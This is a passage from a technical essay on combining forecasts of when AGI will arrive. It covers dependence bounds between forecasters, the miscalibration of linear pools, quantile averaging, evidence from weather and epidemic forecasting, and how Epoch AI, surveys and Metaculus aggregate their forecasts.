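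At a = 1, the signals are independent given the date. At a = 2, any combination of signals can be between half and twice as likely as it would be under independence. The logarithm of the ratio of the actual probability to the probability under independence is the pointwise mutual information.

Suppose that, if AGI arrives in 2031–2035, each of two forecasters has an even chance of seeing an encouraging result. Under independence, the probability that both see one is 0.25. With a = 2, it can be anything from 0.125 to 0.375. It can't be 0.5, because the two would then always see the same result, and a = 2 requires at least a 0.25 probability that only one sees an encouraging result. Every finite bound excludes perfect copying for the same reason. Levy and Razin prove that, with two sources, a finite bound also keeps the rank correlation of their signals strictly between −1 and 1.

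Their theorem describes every conclusion that the published forecasts could support under the bound. If I(t) is the independence product, the possible conclusions are exactly the distributions

λ(t) × I(t) ÷ Z

where each λ(t) can be any number from 1/a to a, and Z rescales the result to sum to one. The pooler therefore needs only the independence product and a. To find the lowest and highest probabilities of an event, she divides or multiplies its odds under the independence product by a².

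For arrival by 2035, the independence product gives odds of 5.98 to 1. With a = 2, the odds can be as low as 1.49 to 1 (a probability of 0.60) or as high as 23.9 to 1 (a probability of 0.96).

| Bound | By 2030 | By 2035 | Later than 2050 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.027 |
| a = 1.5 | 0.25–0.63 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.012–0.058 |
| a = 2 | 0.16–0.75 | 0.60–0.96 | 0.007–0.099 |
| a = 3 | 0.08–0.87 | 0.40–0.98 | 0.003–0.198 |

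The range for 2035 reaches the linear pool's 0.50 only when a is about 2.44. At a = 2, the probability of "later or never" is still just below 0.10, although all three forecasters gave it at least 0.10.

One half of the proof starts from Bayes' rule, which makes the pooled probability of t proportional to p₀(t) × P(s₁, …, sₙ | t). The bound lets us write the joint probability as its value under independence times some λ(t) between 1/a and a. Each forecaster also used Bayes' rule, so P(sᵢ | t) is proportional to pᵢ(t) ÷ p₀(t). Substituting this shows that every pooled forecast the bound allows is proportional to the independence product times λ(t).

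The other half shows that every choice of the λ's is possible without breaking the bound for signals the forecasters might have received but didn't. Levy and Razin construct a case in which the signal behind each forecast was very unlikely, with a probability of ε × pᵢ(t) ÷ p₀(t) for some tiny ε. They set the probability that all forecasters receive these signals to λ(t) times its value under independence, and keep the independent values for cases where at least two forecasters, but not all, receive theirs. The probabilities of the cases where only one forecaster or none does must change to compensate, but the change is so small relative to those probabilities that their ratios to the independent values approach 1 as ε shrinks.

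This construction also shows why limiting the correlation wouldn't be enough, because a pooler could correctly call the correlation negligible and still be badly wrong about the forecasts she has. Suppose two forecasters each have a 1% chance of seeing some rare signal. A correlation of just 0.01 between the two events doubles the probability that both happen, from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the correlation exists only when AGI arrives in 2027–2030, then seeing both signals doubles the odds of that date range compared with assuming independence.

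These details come from the paper's working draft. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2022 describes the same characterisation by the independence product and the bound, and adds group decision making to the applications.

### More forecasters, less protection

If the bound on dependence stays fixed, adding more forecasters can close the range of pooled probabilities around the independence product. Dependence within that bound can change the odds by a factor of at most a², while each new forecast multiplies them again.

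Suppose the prior probability of arrival by 2035 is 0.25 and k people all submit 0.70. Each forecast multiplies the odds by 7. If all but one of the forecasts are copies of that one, the right answer is still 0.70, and the independence product overstates the odds by a factor of 7 to the power k − 1. The range contains the right answer only if a² is at least as large as this factor, so a must be at least 7 to the power (k − 1)/2.

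| Identical forecasts | Independence product | Range at a = 3 | Smallest a that includes 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.645–0.993 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.927–0.999 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.998–0.99998 | 49 |

The value of a would have to be about 6,350 with ten identical forecasts. A pooler who published the range at a = 3 for five copies of one forecast would appear to have allowed for dependence, but she would have reported near certainty based on one person's evidence.

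Levy and Razin show how this could affect investors. In their model, a risky asset pays off in one of two equally likely states, and each investor acts on the lowest probability in her range. Suppose they all give the good state a probability of 0.6 and use a = 3. With six investors, learning that the others agree makes each of them invest less, because the range now extends below 0.6, but with seven it makes each of them invest more.

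Levy and Razin also apply the model to bundles of mortgages, where the dependence is between the loans. Suppose each of 1,000 loans has a 5% chance of default, and a security fails if at least 10% of them default. If the loans are independent, the security almost never fails, and even with a bound of a = 10, the worst-case probability of failure is below one in a million. But if the loans only default together, because of a single event that causes them all to default, the true probability of failure is 5%. They conclude that rating agencies could consider many correlation scenarios and still rate complex securities as if they had ignored correlation.

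The bound can grow with the number of sources, but the range still closes if the bound grows too slowly. If the bound grows fast enough to cover copying, the range can be too wide to be useful when forecasters disagree. For example, if five forecasters' evidence cancels out, so that the independence product gives 0.50, the bound of 49 that five copies required would give a range of 0.0004 to 0.9996. It seems better to merge forecasters who clearly rely on the same source and apply a modest bound to the remaining groups, although this brings back the judgements about grouping that the bound was supposed to avoid.

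### Choosing a bound

Few readers will know intuitively whether a = 2 is a lot of dependence. One way to interpret the number is to work out which conclusions it allows. In the table below, the third column gives the smallest bound at which the 2035 figure is possible, and the last column gives the smallest bound at which the whole distribution is possible.

| Conclusion | By 2035 | Bound for the 2035 figure | Bound for the whole distribution |
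|---|---|---|---|
| C has blurred A's and B's evidence | 0.91 | 1.29 | 1.51 |
| B has blurred A's evidence | 0.60 | 1.98 | 2.83 |
| A has blurred B's evidence | 0.51 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 2.44 | 3.72 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.48 | 2.54 | 4.00 |
| C has seen everything | 0.20 | 4.89 | 11.31 |

A pooler who can't rule out that B is repeating A's evidence should therefore use a bound of at least 2.83. If she also wants to allow for C having seen everything, she needs 11.31, and the range for 2035 becomes 0.04–0.999. A bound that allows one plausible dependence structure also allows every other structure equally far from independence, including those in which the forecasters' combined evidence is much stronger than independent evidence would be.

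Choosing the bound is easier if the pooler knows what decision the forecast will inform. In the earlier example, full preparation cost €3 million and prevented a loss of €10 million, so it was the best option if the probability of AGI by 2035 was above 0.30. The lowest probability in the range falls to 0.30 when a is about 3.7. The pooler can report that full preparation is the best option for any bound below 3.7, and let readers judge whether the dependence could be greater. This seems more useful than defending a particular value of a, but it only works for decisions with a known threshold.

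Software convenience is a poor reason for choosing a bound. Levy and Razin point out that popular families of joint distributions can limit the dependence without anyone intending it. In one family they discuss, the correlation can never exceed 1/3, so a pooler who tried every setting would still have considered only mild dependence. Moody's had a similar problem. One of its models simulated each loan in 1,250 scenarios, but the agency later told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that its stress scenarios hadn't been severe enough. With another model, analysts took the worst case and multiplied it by a factor to make it worse.

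### Averaging over the assumptions

A pooler who can assign probabilities to the dependence assumptions could report a weighted average of the results instead of a range. If she considers it equally likely that everyone's evidence is separate, that B has a blurred version of A's, and that C has seen everything, the average probability of arrival by 2035 is 0.55. Anyone who believes those weights would be right to use this figure in a decision.

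But the weights have to account for the forecasts. A and B gave similar distributions, which is more likely if one was repeating the other. Working out how much more likely would require knowing what each might have forecast under each assumption.

The average also hides how much the assumptions matter. In the correlation sweep, the variance of the average date is linear in the correlation, so someone who thinks 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally likely reports the same standard deviation of 4.4 years as someone who is certain of 0.5. A range would distinguish them. But a range doesn't show which values are more likely, and readers may wrongly treat 0.60–0.96 as a 95% confidence interval or assume the truth is probably near the middle.

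Averaging doesn't solve the problem of growing panels either. If every assumption in the average satisfies the same fixed bound, the average lies within the range, so it also approaches the independence product.

Levy and Razin (2021), in *A maximum likelihood approach to combining forecasts*, study someone who selects the dependence structure that makes the observed forecasts most likely. To calculate her combined forecast, we divide each forecast by the prior and rescale the resulting factors so that each forecaster's largest is 1. We then multiply the prior for each date range by the smallest factor any forecaster gives it, and rescale the results to sum to one. In the running example, the probability of arrival by 2035 is 0.61. B has no influence there, because A's rescaled factors are never larger than B's. Extra copies of any forecast also have no effect, so the rule passes the duplicate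 test.

The rule passes because it nearly always finds dependence. Correlated sources are more likely than independent ones to produce any particular set of forecasts, so in the most likely explanation, moderate forecasts are noisy versions of extreme ones. The rule would give the same pooled answer for ten forecasters who all say 0.70 based on separate evidence as for ten copies of one forecast. The high likelihood of dependence isn't evidence that the forecasters copied each other, because the rule would have found dependence either way.

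### How people respond to unknown correlation

Two readers who accept the same range may still want to act on different parts of it. In *Ambiguous Correlation*, Epstein and Halevy (2017) tested whether people dislike not knowing how two uncertain things are related. They showed participants two urns, each containing two balls that could be red or black, and said nothing about how the urns' contents were related. Participants chose between betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one urn and betting on whether two balls, one from each urn, would match in colour.

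Suppose someone would rather bet on red from one urn than on "same", and would also rather bet on black from that urn than on "different". No probabilities can justify both preferences. The probabilities of red and black sum to one, as do those of "same" and "different", so red can't be more likely than "same" while black is also more likely than "different". A natural explanation is that the person dislikes bets that depend on the unknown relation between the urns.

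To detect strict preferences, Epstein and Halevy varied the prizes between $25 and $26 and looked for people who would accept the smaller prize to get the bet they preferred. Of the 129 participants who chose consistently, 25 favoured the single urn in the way just described, while 10 showed the reverse pattern. Another 34 chose as if they believed the urns were more likely to be similar than opposite, or more likely to be opposite than similar. In a second version, 74 other people compared each bet with sums of money, and 25 of them favoured the single urn while 18 showed the reverse pattern.

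Aversion to unknown correlation was also only loosely related to the better-known aversion to unknown odds. In the first version of the experiment, 60 people strictly preferred an urn with one red and one black ball to an urn with unknown contents, but only 12 of them were among the 25 who avoided bets on the relation between urns. A pooler who publishes only the cautious end of a range therefore makes a choice that many readers wouldn't make for themselves. The experiment doesn't show whether those readers would be right, and students betting on urns for $25 may behave differently from governments planning for AGI.

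Epstein and Halevy also describe a model that falls between averaging and planning for the worst case. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the urns, but values a bet less if its prospects differ between hypotheses. Suppose a contract pays €1 if AGI arrives by 2035, and the probability of that is 0.86 if the forecasters' evidence is separate or 0.20 if C has seen everything. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, the average value is 53 cents. Someone who averages the square roots of the two values and squares the result would pay 47 cents, and someone who considers only the worst case would pay 20 cents.

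### What a reader needs in a published table

A table of ranges should describe each dependence assumption in words as well as numbers, name the forecasters, and show whether the pooler counted any of them as a group. It should also include the independence product, since every range under Levy and Razin's bound is calculated from it.

The ends of the ranges for different years can come from different distributions. At a = 2, the lowest probability of arrival by 2030 is 0.16 and the lowest by 2035 is 0.60, but the distribution that gives 0.16 by 2030 gives 0.79 by 2035. Readers who need a complete cautious distribution have to be given one separately.

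The choice of date ranges also affects the result, because merging them changes the independence product. If a pooler first reduces the forecasts to "by 2035 or not", the range at a = 2 is 0.66–0.97 instead of 0.60–0.96.

The prior matters much more. With the same two outcomes and the same bound, raising the prior probability of arrival by 2035 from 0.25 to 0.40 changes the range from 0.66–0.97 to 0.33–0.89. The range falls because the higher prior makes the forecasts of 0.70 and 0.60 weaker evidence for early arrival and C's 0.20 stronger evidence against it. No bound on dependence accounts for the effect of the prior, so a pooler who isn't sure what prior the forecasters started from should publish the table for several priors.

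## What protection against dependence costs in calibration

The linear pool needs no dependence bound or prior, and its guarantees hold however the forecasters' evidence overlaps. But Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness.

For example, suppose two forecasters start from a prior of 0.5 and each sees a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. Each forecaster is calibrated and gives the event a probability of either 0.70 or 0.30. When both give 0.70, their average is also 0.70, but the event happens 84% of the time.

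### Why averaging makes calibrated forecasts too unsure

For a yes-or-no event, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the weighted average of the forecasts p₁, …, pₙ. If forecaster i is calibrated, y averages pᵢ over all the occasions on which she says pᵢ, so pᵢy has the same expected value as pᵢ². Writing E for an expected value, we get

E[p(y − p)] = Σ wᵢ E[pᵢ²] − E[p²] = Σ wᵢ E[(pᵢ − p)²]

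The right-hand side is the forecasters' average squared disagreement, which is positive if they ever disagree. If the pool were calibrated, the left-hand side would be zero. Since the pool is right on average over all occasions, a positive left-hand side means the event tends to happen more often than the pool predicts when p is high, and less often when p is low.

The proof requires at least two forecasters with positive weight whose forecasts sometimes differ. It makes no assumption about dependence, but dependence affects the size of the problem because forecasters with nearly the same evidence seldom disagree by much.

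Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* extends the theorem to distributions over dates. If a forecaster gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the date it actually arrives, it arrives at her 40th percentile, or 0.4. Over many events, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If they bunch in the middle, their variance is smaller and her distributions are too wide.

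The linear pool averages cumulative probabilities, so its percentile for each event is the average of the forecasters' percentiles. An average varies less than the things averaged unless they move together perfectly. Suppose every forecaster's percentiles have a variance of 1/12 and cover the full range from 0 to 1. If the forecasts sometimes differ, the pool's percentiles must have a smaller variance, so the pool is too wide. Forecasters can meet both conditions without being fully calibrated.

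Gneiting and Ranjan also prove that if forecasters use their own evidence correctly and sometimes differ, no information structure makes the linear pool right on every occasion. Averaging is therefore a hedge between assumptions about dependence, and isn't the correct rule under any of them. When forecasters have separate evidence, the correct rule can need weights that sum to more than one. In one of Gneiting and Ranjan's examples, two independent quantities affect the probability of an event, and each forecaster knows one of them. The correct rule converts the forecasts to z-scores and adds them, with each weight above one. If both weights are 1.41, two forecasts of 0.70 combine to 0.93.

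### Ten forecasters and two loss functions

The theorem shows that averaging harms calibration, but a pooler also needs to know how that harm compares with the harm from wrongly assuming independence. Suppose ten forecasters start from a prior of 0.5 and each sees a signal that is right 70% of the time. They may all have seen the same signal, or ten separate ones.

If all ten forecasters saw the same favourable signal, each says 0.70, so the average is also 0.70, which is correct. The independence product multiplies the odds by 7/3 ten times and gives 0.9998. If the forecasters saw separate signals, the product is correct and the average is too close to 0.5. For example, when seven forecasters say 0.70 and three say 0.30, the average is 0.58, but the event happens 97% of the time.

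The table gives each rule's excess loss, which is its expected loss minus that of the right combination. The middle rows show compromises that treat the ten forecasters as two, three or five independent ones by multiplying their total log-odds by 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5. Log loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Rule | Squared loss, same signal | Squared loss, separate signals | Log loss, same signal | Log loss, separate signals |
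|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Count ten as two | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Count ten as three | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Count ten as five | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Independence product | 0.090 | 0 | 1.93 | 0 |

If the pooler assigns probability q to all ten having seen the same signal, the product's expected excess under squared loss is 0.090q and the average's is 0.113(1 − q). The product is therefore better under squared loss when q is below about 0.56. Under log loss, it is better only when q is below 0.14.

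The thresholds differ because log loss penalises near certainty much more heavily than squared loss when the event fails to happen. Even when everyone has seen the same favourable signal, that occurs 30% of the time. Squared loss can't exceed 1 on those occasions, but the product's log loss is about 8.5. If the product's forecast were 0.95, its excess would be 0.063 under squared loss and 0.32 under log loss. Its actual forecast of 0.9998 increases the squared excess by less than half but multiplies the log excess by six.

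The choice of score matters more with larger panels. Under squared loss, the product's excess loss from duplication is at most 0.09, while under log loss it grows by about a quarter of a nat with each extra copy. With a hundred forecasters, the thresholds are 66% under squared loss and 2% under log loss. The log loss figures are more relevant to someone who would drop every precaution if a forecast were nearly certain.

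Neither the average nor the product looks attractive to a pooler who doesn't know how likely duplication is. Counting the ten forecasts as three has a largest excess of 0.052 under squared loss and 0.23 under log loss, which is better than the worst case of either one. But it still gives 0.93 when ten people repeat one forecast of 0.70.

The thresholds also assume that the pooler chooses a rule before seeing the forecasts. If any of the forecasters disagree, she knows that they didn't all see the same signal. Ten forecasters with separate signals all agree less than 3% of the time, so if all ten agree and she had thought duplication 50% likely, she should now think it 97% likely. AGI forecasters rarely give identical forecasts even when they share evidence, so their disagreement is a much weaker sign that their evidence is separate.

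### How overconfidence can offset the extra width

The theorem about percentiles implies that a linear pool of overconfident forecasters can be better calibrated than its members, as Hora found. The members' percentiles have a variance above 1/12, because too many events fall in the tails of their distributions. Averaging reduces this variance and may bring it close to 1/12.

The amount of overconfidence the pool can absorb depends on the correlation between forecasters' errors. Suppose ten forecasters all state the same standard deviation and, as in the correlation sweep, each one's central date typically misses by 6 years. The linear pool's variance is the variance they state plus the variance of their central dates. The table compares the pool's average width with the typical error of the average central date.

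| Correlation | Typical error of the average date | Pool's standard deviation if each forecaster states 6 years | Stated standard deviation at which the pool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 7.9 | None |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pool has the right width only if each forecaster claims a standard deviation of 1.9 years, less than a third of her typical error. At 0.2, the pool is too wide even if every forecaster claims to know the exact date, because the spread of their dates alone is 5.1 years.

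When the correlation is high, averaging does little harm to calibration but also does little to correct overconfidence. At a correlation of 0.9, honest forecasters produce a pool that is only about half a year too wide. If they each claim a standard deviation of 3 years instead, the pool's standard deviation is 3.5 years, far below the typical error of 5.7 years. AGI forecasters probably share a lot of evidence, so this case may be closer to their situation. The miscalibration theorem would then be a minor concern for them, much smaller than shared overconfidence.

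Disagreement can also widen the pool when the forecasters' average is no less accurate than usual. If the errors are normal and every pair has the same correlation, the spread of the dates on a particular occasion is unrelated to the error of their average.

### Averaging dates instead of probabilities

Quantile averaging, also called Vincent averaging, reduces the extra width by averaging the forecasters' dates at each probability level. If one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034 and another gives it a 50% chance by 2040, the pooled forecast gives it a 50% chance by 2037.

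The normal forecasts used earlier were centred on 2034 and 2040, with standard deviations of 4 and 8 years. Their quantile average is a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 6 years. The linear pool's standard deviation was 7 years, and the average date's typical error was at most 6 years. So if the forecasts are unbiased and the forecasters state their uncertainty accurately, the quantile average of normal forecasts is wide enough whatever the correlation.

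Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared averaging probabilities with averaging quantiles, and *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) reviews this line of work. The two pools always have the same mean, and the quantile average is never wider. If the forecasts all belong to a family such as the normal distributions, the quantile average also keeps their shape, which can improve calibration if the truth has that shape too.

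Quantile averages can still be too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasters whose average has an expected squared error of 2.8. The quantile average has an expected variance of 3.5, and the linear pool's is 4.2.

A more serious problem is that the width of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are, which is also true of covariance intersection. Moving the second forecast from 2040 to 2100 would leave the standard deviation at 6 years. Duplicate forecasts also shift the quantile average towards the duplicated view, as they do with the linear pool.

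Quantile averaging also gives too much weight to "never". The average of a date and "never" is "never", so the quantile average gives "never" the highest probability that any forecaster gives it. If one person in a panel of a hundred gives "never" a 30% chance and everyone else gives it none, the quantile average gives it 30% and the linear pool gives it 0.3%. A pooler can avoid this by conditioning on AGI arriving, but she then has to pool the probability of "never" separately.

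Many published AGI forecasts give only a median. The average of these medians is the median of the quantile average. In the running example, medians of 2032, 2034 and 2046 average 2037, while the linear pool reaches 50% at the end of 2035. Song and colleagues cite some support for asking for medians, from experiments with skewed data in which people estimated medians fairly accurately but gave means that were too close to the median.

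### Evidence from weather, markets and epidemics

With enough past outcomes, a pooler can correct the linear pool's width directly. *Combining Predictive Distributions* tests two ways to do this. The spread-adjusted pool narrows or widens each forecast around its median by a factor c before averaging. The beta-transformed pool adjusts the linear pool's cumulative probabilities using a curve with parameters α and β. If both are 1, the linear pool is unchanged. If they are equal and above 1, the curve lowers cumulative probabilities below 0.5 and raises those above it, which narrows the distribution.

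Gneiting and Ranjan first simulated three calibrated forecasters who shared some information and each had some of their own. They then pooled eight weather models' two-day-ahead forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, fitting the pools on 500 days and testing them on 559 others. Their third test used one-day-ahead forecasts of S&P 500 returns from two statistical models, with 4,133 days for fitting and 4,298 for testing. The table shows average log loss on the test data. The loss can be negative because these forecasts are densities, which can exceed one.

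| | Best single forecast | Linear pool | Beta-transformed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.992 | 1.922 | 1.886 |
| Seattle temperatures | 2.041 | 2.010 | 1.960 |
| S&P 500 returns | −3.458 | −3.469 | −3.470 |

The linear pool beat every individual forecast in all three tests, despite being too wide. In the simulation, its typical standard deviation was 1.94, larger than any of the three forecasters' and well above the beta-transformed pool's 1.57. In the Seattle test, the percentiles at which outcomes fell in its forecasts had a variance of 0.057, compared with 0.083 for a calibrated forecast, and correcting its width reduced the log loss by more than pooling had. The correction made almost no difference for stock returns. A single model that used both kinds of information about returns did slightly better than any of the pools, with a log loss of −3.473.

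The Seattle data also let the fitting procedure deal with dependence. Two of the eight weather models took their starting conditions from the same US government centre, and their forecasts were highly correlated. All the fitted pools gave one of the two the largest weight and the other none. Someone pooling AGI forecasts can't do the same, because there are no outcomes to fit the weights to.

Epidemic forecasting is a closer comparison for AGI, because some of its forecasts cover longer periods and come from only a few models. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that simple linear pools tend to produce short-term forecasts that are too wide. But for longer-term predictions of COVID-19, a trimmed linear pool did best, because the models tended to be more overconfident. These longer-term efforts had as few as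 four models, compared with more than 40 for some short-term forecasts. Pooling also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In one study of West Nile virus in the United States, the historical average beat the pool and most of the models.

Howerton and colleagues used simulations to examine why different pooling rules suit different kinds of disagreement. They created four models of an outbreak in a population of 1,000, each with a different assumption about how fast the disease spreads. In one version, the models also differed in their assumptions about whether immunity fades. They generated 1,000 outcomes under each of ten possible futures and scored the pools with a rule that rewards putting probability close to the outcome.

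When the models disagreed about fading immunity, the linear pool beat the quantile average for total cases in 84% of the simulated outcomes. Lasting immunity typically led to 500–1,000 cases in a year, and fading immunity could lead to 1,500–2,000. The quantile average put one of its peaks between these ranges, at totals that were unlikely under either assumption.

When the models forecast the highest number of cases in a single week, they differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. The quantile average was better in 54% of outcomes, and in 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' estimates. So the linear pool did better when forecasters disagreed about which of two futures would happen, and the quantile average did better when they had made noisy estimates of the same quantity. These percentages come from invented epidemics, so they don't measure how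 often one rule would beat the other on real forecasts.

### Which of these results apply to AGI dates

Recalibration requires outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the beta-transformed pool to waiting times, which resemble arrival dates, and also has to estimate the pool's parameters from past data. The paper claims that pooling two calibrated forecasts this way produces a calibrated forecast. However, *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) explains that the beta transformation's two parameters can only correct the variance of the percentiles, and that full calibration requires a more flexible curve with more parameters to estimate.

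A pooler could borrow parameters from another field, but would have no justification for using them. For the Seattle temperature data, α and β were both 1.467. Applying that curve to the linear pool in the running example would lower the probability of AGI by 2030 from 0.25 to 0.20, leave 2035 at 0.50 and raise 2050 from 0.78 to 0.84. Whether this would improve the forecast depends on how overconfident and dependent the AGI forecasters are, and the Seattle data contain no information about either.

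Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that the plain linear pool may be the best choice when data are scarce, despite its theoretical faults. They also suggest leaving its width alone when the experts are overconfident, and narrowing it when each expert's uncertainty is about right. AGI forecasting certainly has too little data, and experience with longer-term COVID-19 predictions gives a weak reason to expect AGI forecasters to be overconfident.

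Short-range AI questions would be a better source of parameters than the weather, because many of them resolve within a year or two. But parameters fitted to short-range questions may not suit AGI forecasts, which often extend over decades. In epidemic forecasting, a linear pool that was too wide for forecasts a few weeks ahead was not obviously too wide for longer periods. Neyman cites a finding that numerical weather models do worse than historical averages beyond ten days, so a correction that works for two-day weather forecasts could be useless for two-week forecasts.

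AI forecasters could eventually provide much more data, since they can answer thousands of short-range questions. A pooler could use the outcomes to measure how correlated their errors are and find which pooling rule would have worked best. But she would still have to assume that the dependence between AI systems on questions that resolve quickly resembles the dependence between people forecasting AGI.

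The arrival of AGI will not settle which pool was calibrated either. In the example at the start of this section, the average assigned 0.70 to events that happened 84% of the time. Detecting a gap that large with reasonable confidence would take about 40 resolved questions with unrelated outcomes, and AGI will provide only one. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, the linear pool will have assigned that outcome a probability of 0.50 and the independence product 0.14. That would favour the linear pool by a factor of 3.5, which is useful evidence but not enough to rule out that the product was the better method and this outcome was bad luck.

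Howerton and colleagues recommend that, when nobody can test the pooling rules, poolers should choose one based on what they think the disagreement between forecasters means. For AGI, a dispute about whether current training methods will keep working concerns which future will happen, so linear pooling is the better choice. When two forecasters use nearly the same model but estimate a growth rate differently, their disagreement is more like the noise in the simulation's estimates. A pooler could therefore average quantiles within groups that share a model, then pool linearly across the groups. This seems sensible, but she would have to classify the disagreements without any outcomes to check her judgment against.

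They also suggest checking whether the choice of rule would change the decision. The organisation in the earlier example should prepare fully if the probability of AGI by 2035 is above 0.30, and the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the independence product all give a probability above that.

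## How published AGI forecasts are combined

Organisations that publish combined AGI forecasts have also had to choose their pooling rules without any outcomes to test them on. Most use medians or averages, so duplicated forecasts mainly shift the combined forecast without new evidence, rather than making it too narrow. The weights are based on trust, recency or panel membership, not on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

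### Epoch AI's two averages

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined ten forecasts in a literature review of work up to January 2023. Five came from explicit models and five from people's overall judgement. Eight staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially right, and how likely each judgement-based forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch turned the average ratings into weights.

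| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors: when the computing power needed for AGI, judged by comparison with brains and evolution, becomes affordable | 0.50 | 8% | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors: AI research as a long run of failed attempts | 0.28 | 6% | 11% |
| Phase transitions: how often the economy has moved to a new mode of growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% |
| Insights: the share of the necessary discoveries made so far | 0.03 | 4% | 8% |
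| Whole brain emulation: when a computer could simulate a human brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% |
| Published linear average | | 8% | 27% |

Epoch justified linear averaging here by treating the models as rival hypotheses. The probability of AGI is then the average of the probabilities the models give, each weighted by the probability that the model is right. Agreement between two models isn't extra evidence under this interpretation, so dependence needs no correction as long as the weights are the probabilities that each model is right. If two models are variants of one idea, they should share its weight.

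The published 8% for 2030 can't be the weighted average of the figures in the table, since no model exceeds 8% and four are below it. Those figures average 6% for 2030 and 29% for 2050. The published figure probably differs because Epoch fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each model's figures and averaged the curves, which needn't pass through the original points.

The weights affect the result much more than the curve fitting does. One staff member's weights give a 16% probability of AGI by 2050, and another's give 41%. Epoch warned that the result was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the aggregation method.

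Epoch combined the judgement-based forecasts using a weighted geometric mean of the odds, which for a yes-or-no question is the logarithmic pool. The result was 25% by 2030 and 57% by 2050. The weights hardly matter here, since averaging the five 2050 forecasts linearly with each staff member's weights in turn gives results between 54% and 59%.

That stability could mean that the forecasters shared evidence. Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast used her own biological anchors model, and Holden Karnofsky drew on several models in the review. A reader of Epoch's LessWrong post pointed out that the two also influenced each other through conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety had taken the biological anchors model into account. The reader asked whether the weights corrected for this. Epoch had asked its staff about calibration rather than overlap, and the review contains no estimate of the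 effect of overlap.

Epoch described the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements as "posterior-forming". If we take the models' 27% as the prior for 2050 and treat the five judgements as separate evidence, the independence product gives 99% instead of 57%.

### Surveys and panels

According to Epoch, AI Impacts' 2022 survey used the same procedure to fit a curve to each respondent's answers. An average of such curves is a linear pool with equal weights, so a large group who had all read the same papers would dominate it. Only 738 of the 4,271 researchers invited replied, and if those who expect AGI soon were more likely to reply, the whole sample is biased toward early dates, which no choice of weights can correct.

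The Forecasting Research Institute reports panel medians, which respond to duplicates more abruptly. In the running example, the median forecast for arrival by 2035 is B's 0.60. Adding two more copies of A raises it to 0.70. Copies of A are then a majority, so the median stays at 0.70 whatever B and C forecast. But in a large panel, a single copy or a single extreme forecast barely moves the median.

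Hadshar and the institute report that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the institute's four-month 2022 tournament, though only about 30 superforecasters answered the AGI questions. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval of 2035–2120. Each end of that interval is the median of the panelists' answers for that end, so the interval reflects how unsure a typical panelist was but not how much the panelists disagreed. If three people gave intervals of 2028–2032, 2038–2042 and 2058–2062, the medians would be 2038 and 2042, a four-year interval for a panel whose dates span three decades.

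Tournament teams also summarized their arguments, and these summaries are unusually direct evidence of overlap. One team cited Metaculus, Cotra and the AI Impacts survey, and suggested that without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to defer somewhat to those who had studied the question. A pool that includes both the tournament and Metaculus therefore counts some of Metaculus twice.

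### Metaculus

Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast, ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the newer ones more weight. It excludes AI forecasters by default. For yes-or-no questions, it reports the weighted median. Its FAQ doesn't specify how it combines whole distributions on date questions, but if every forecaster submitted the same distribution, a weighted average of the curves and a date-by-date median would both return that distribution.

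Recency weights strongly affect the pooled forecast when news arrives. In the formula Metaculus has used, the nth oldest forecast has a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, roughly the number on its main AGI question, the oldest 1,600 forecasts would have less than 3% of the total weight. If 90 users revised their forecasts after reading one report, those 90 forecasts would have about two thirds. The weighting lets the pooled forecast respond quickly to news, but it also gives most of the influence to people who have just reacted to the same news.

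To limit copying, Metaculus hides the community forecast when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. By default, it also withdraws a forecast that a user hasn't reaffirmed after 10% of the question's lifetime. This rule has no practical effect on the main AGI question, which opened in 2020 and closes in 2199, because 10% of its lifetime is 18 years.

Scoring can encourage forecasters to copy the community forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proved that someone who knows nothing about a question can improve her relative Brier score, which compares squared losses, by submitting the community average instead of abstaining. One of its authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months by mindlessly repeating the community median.

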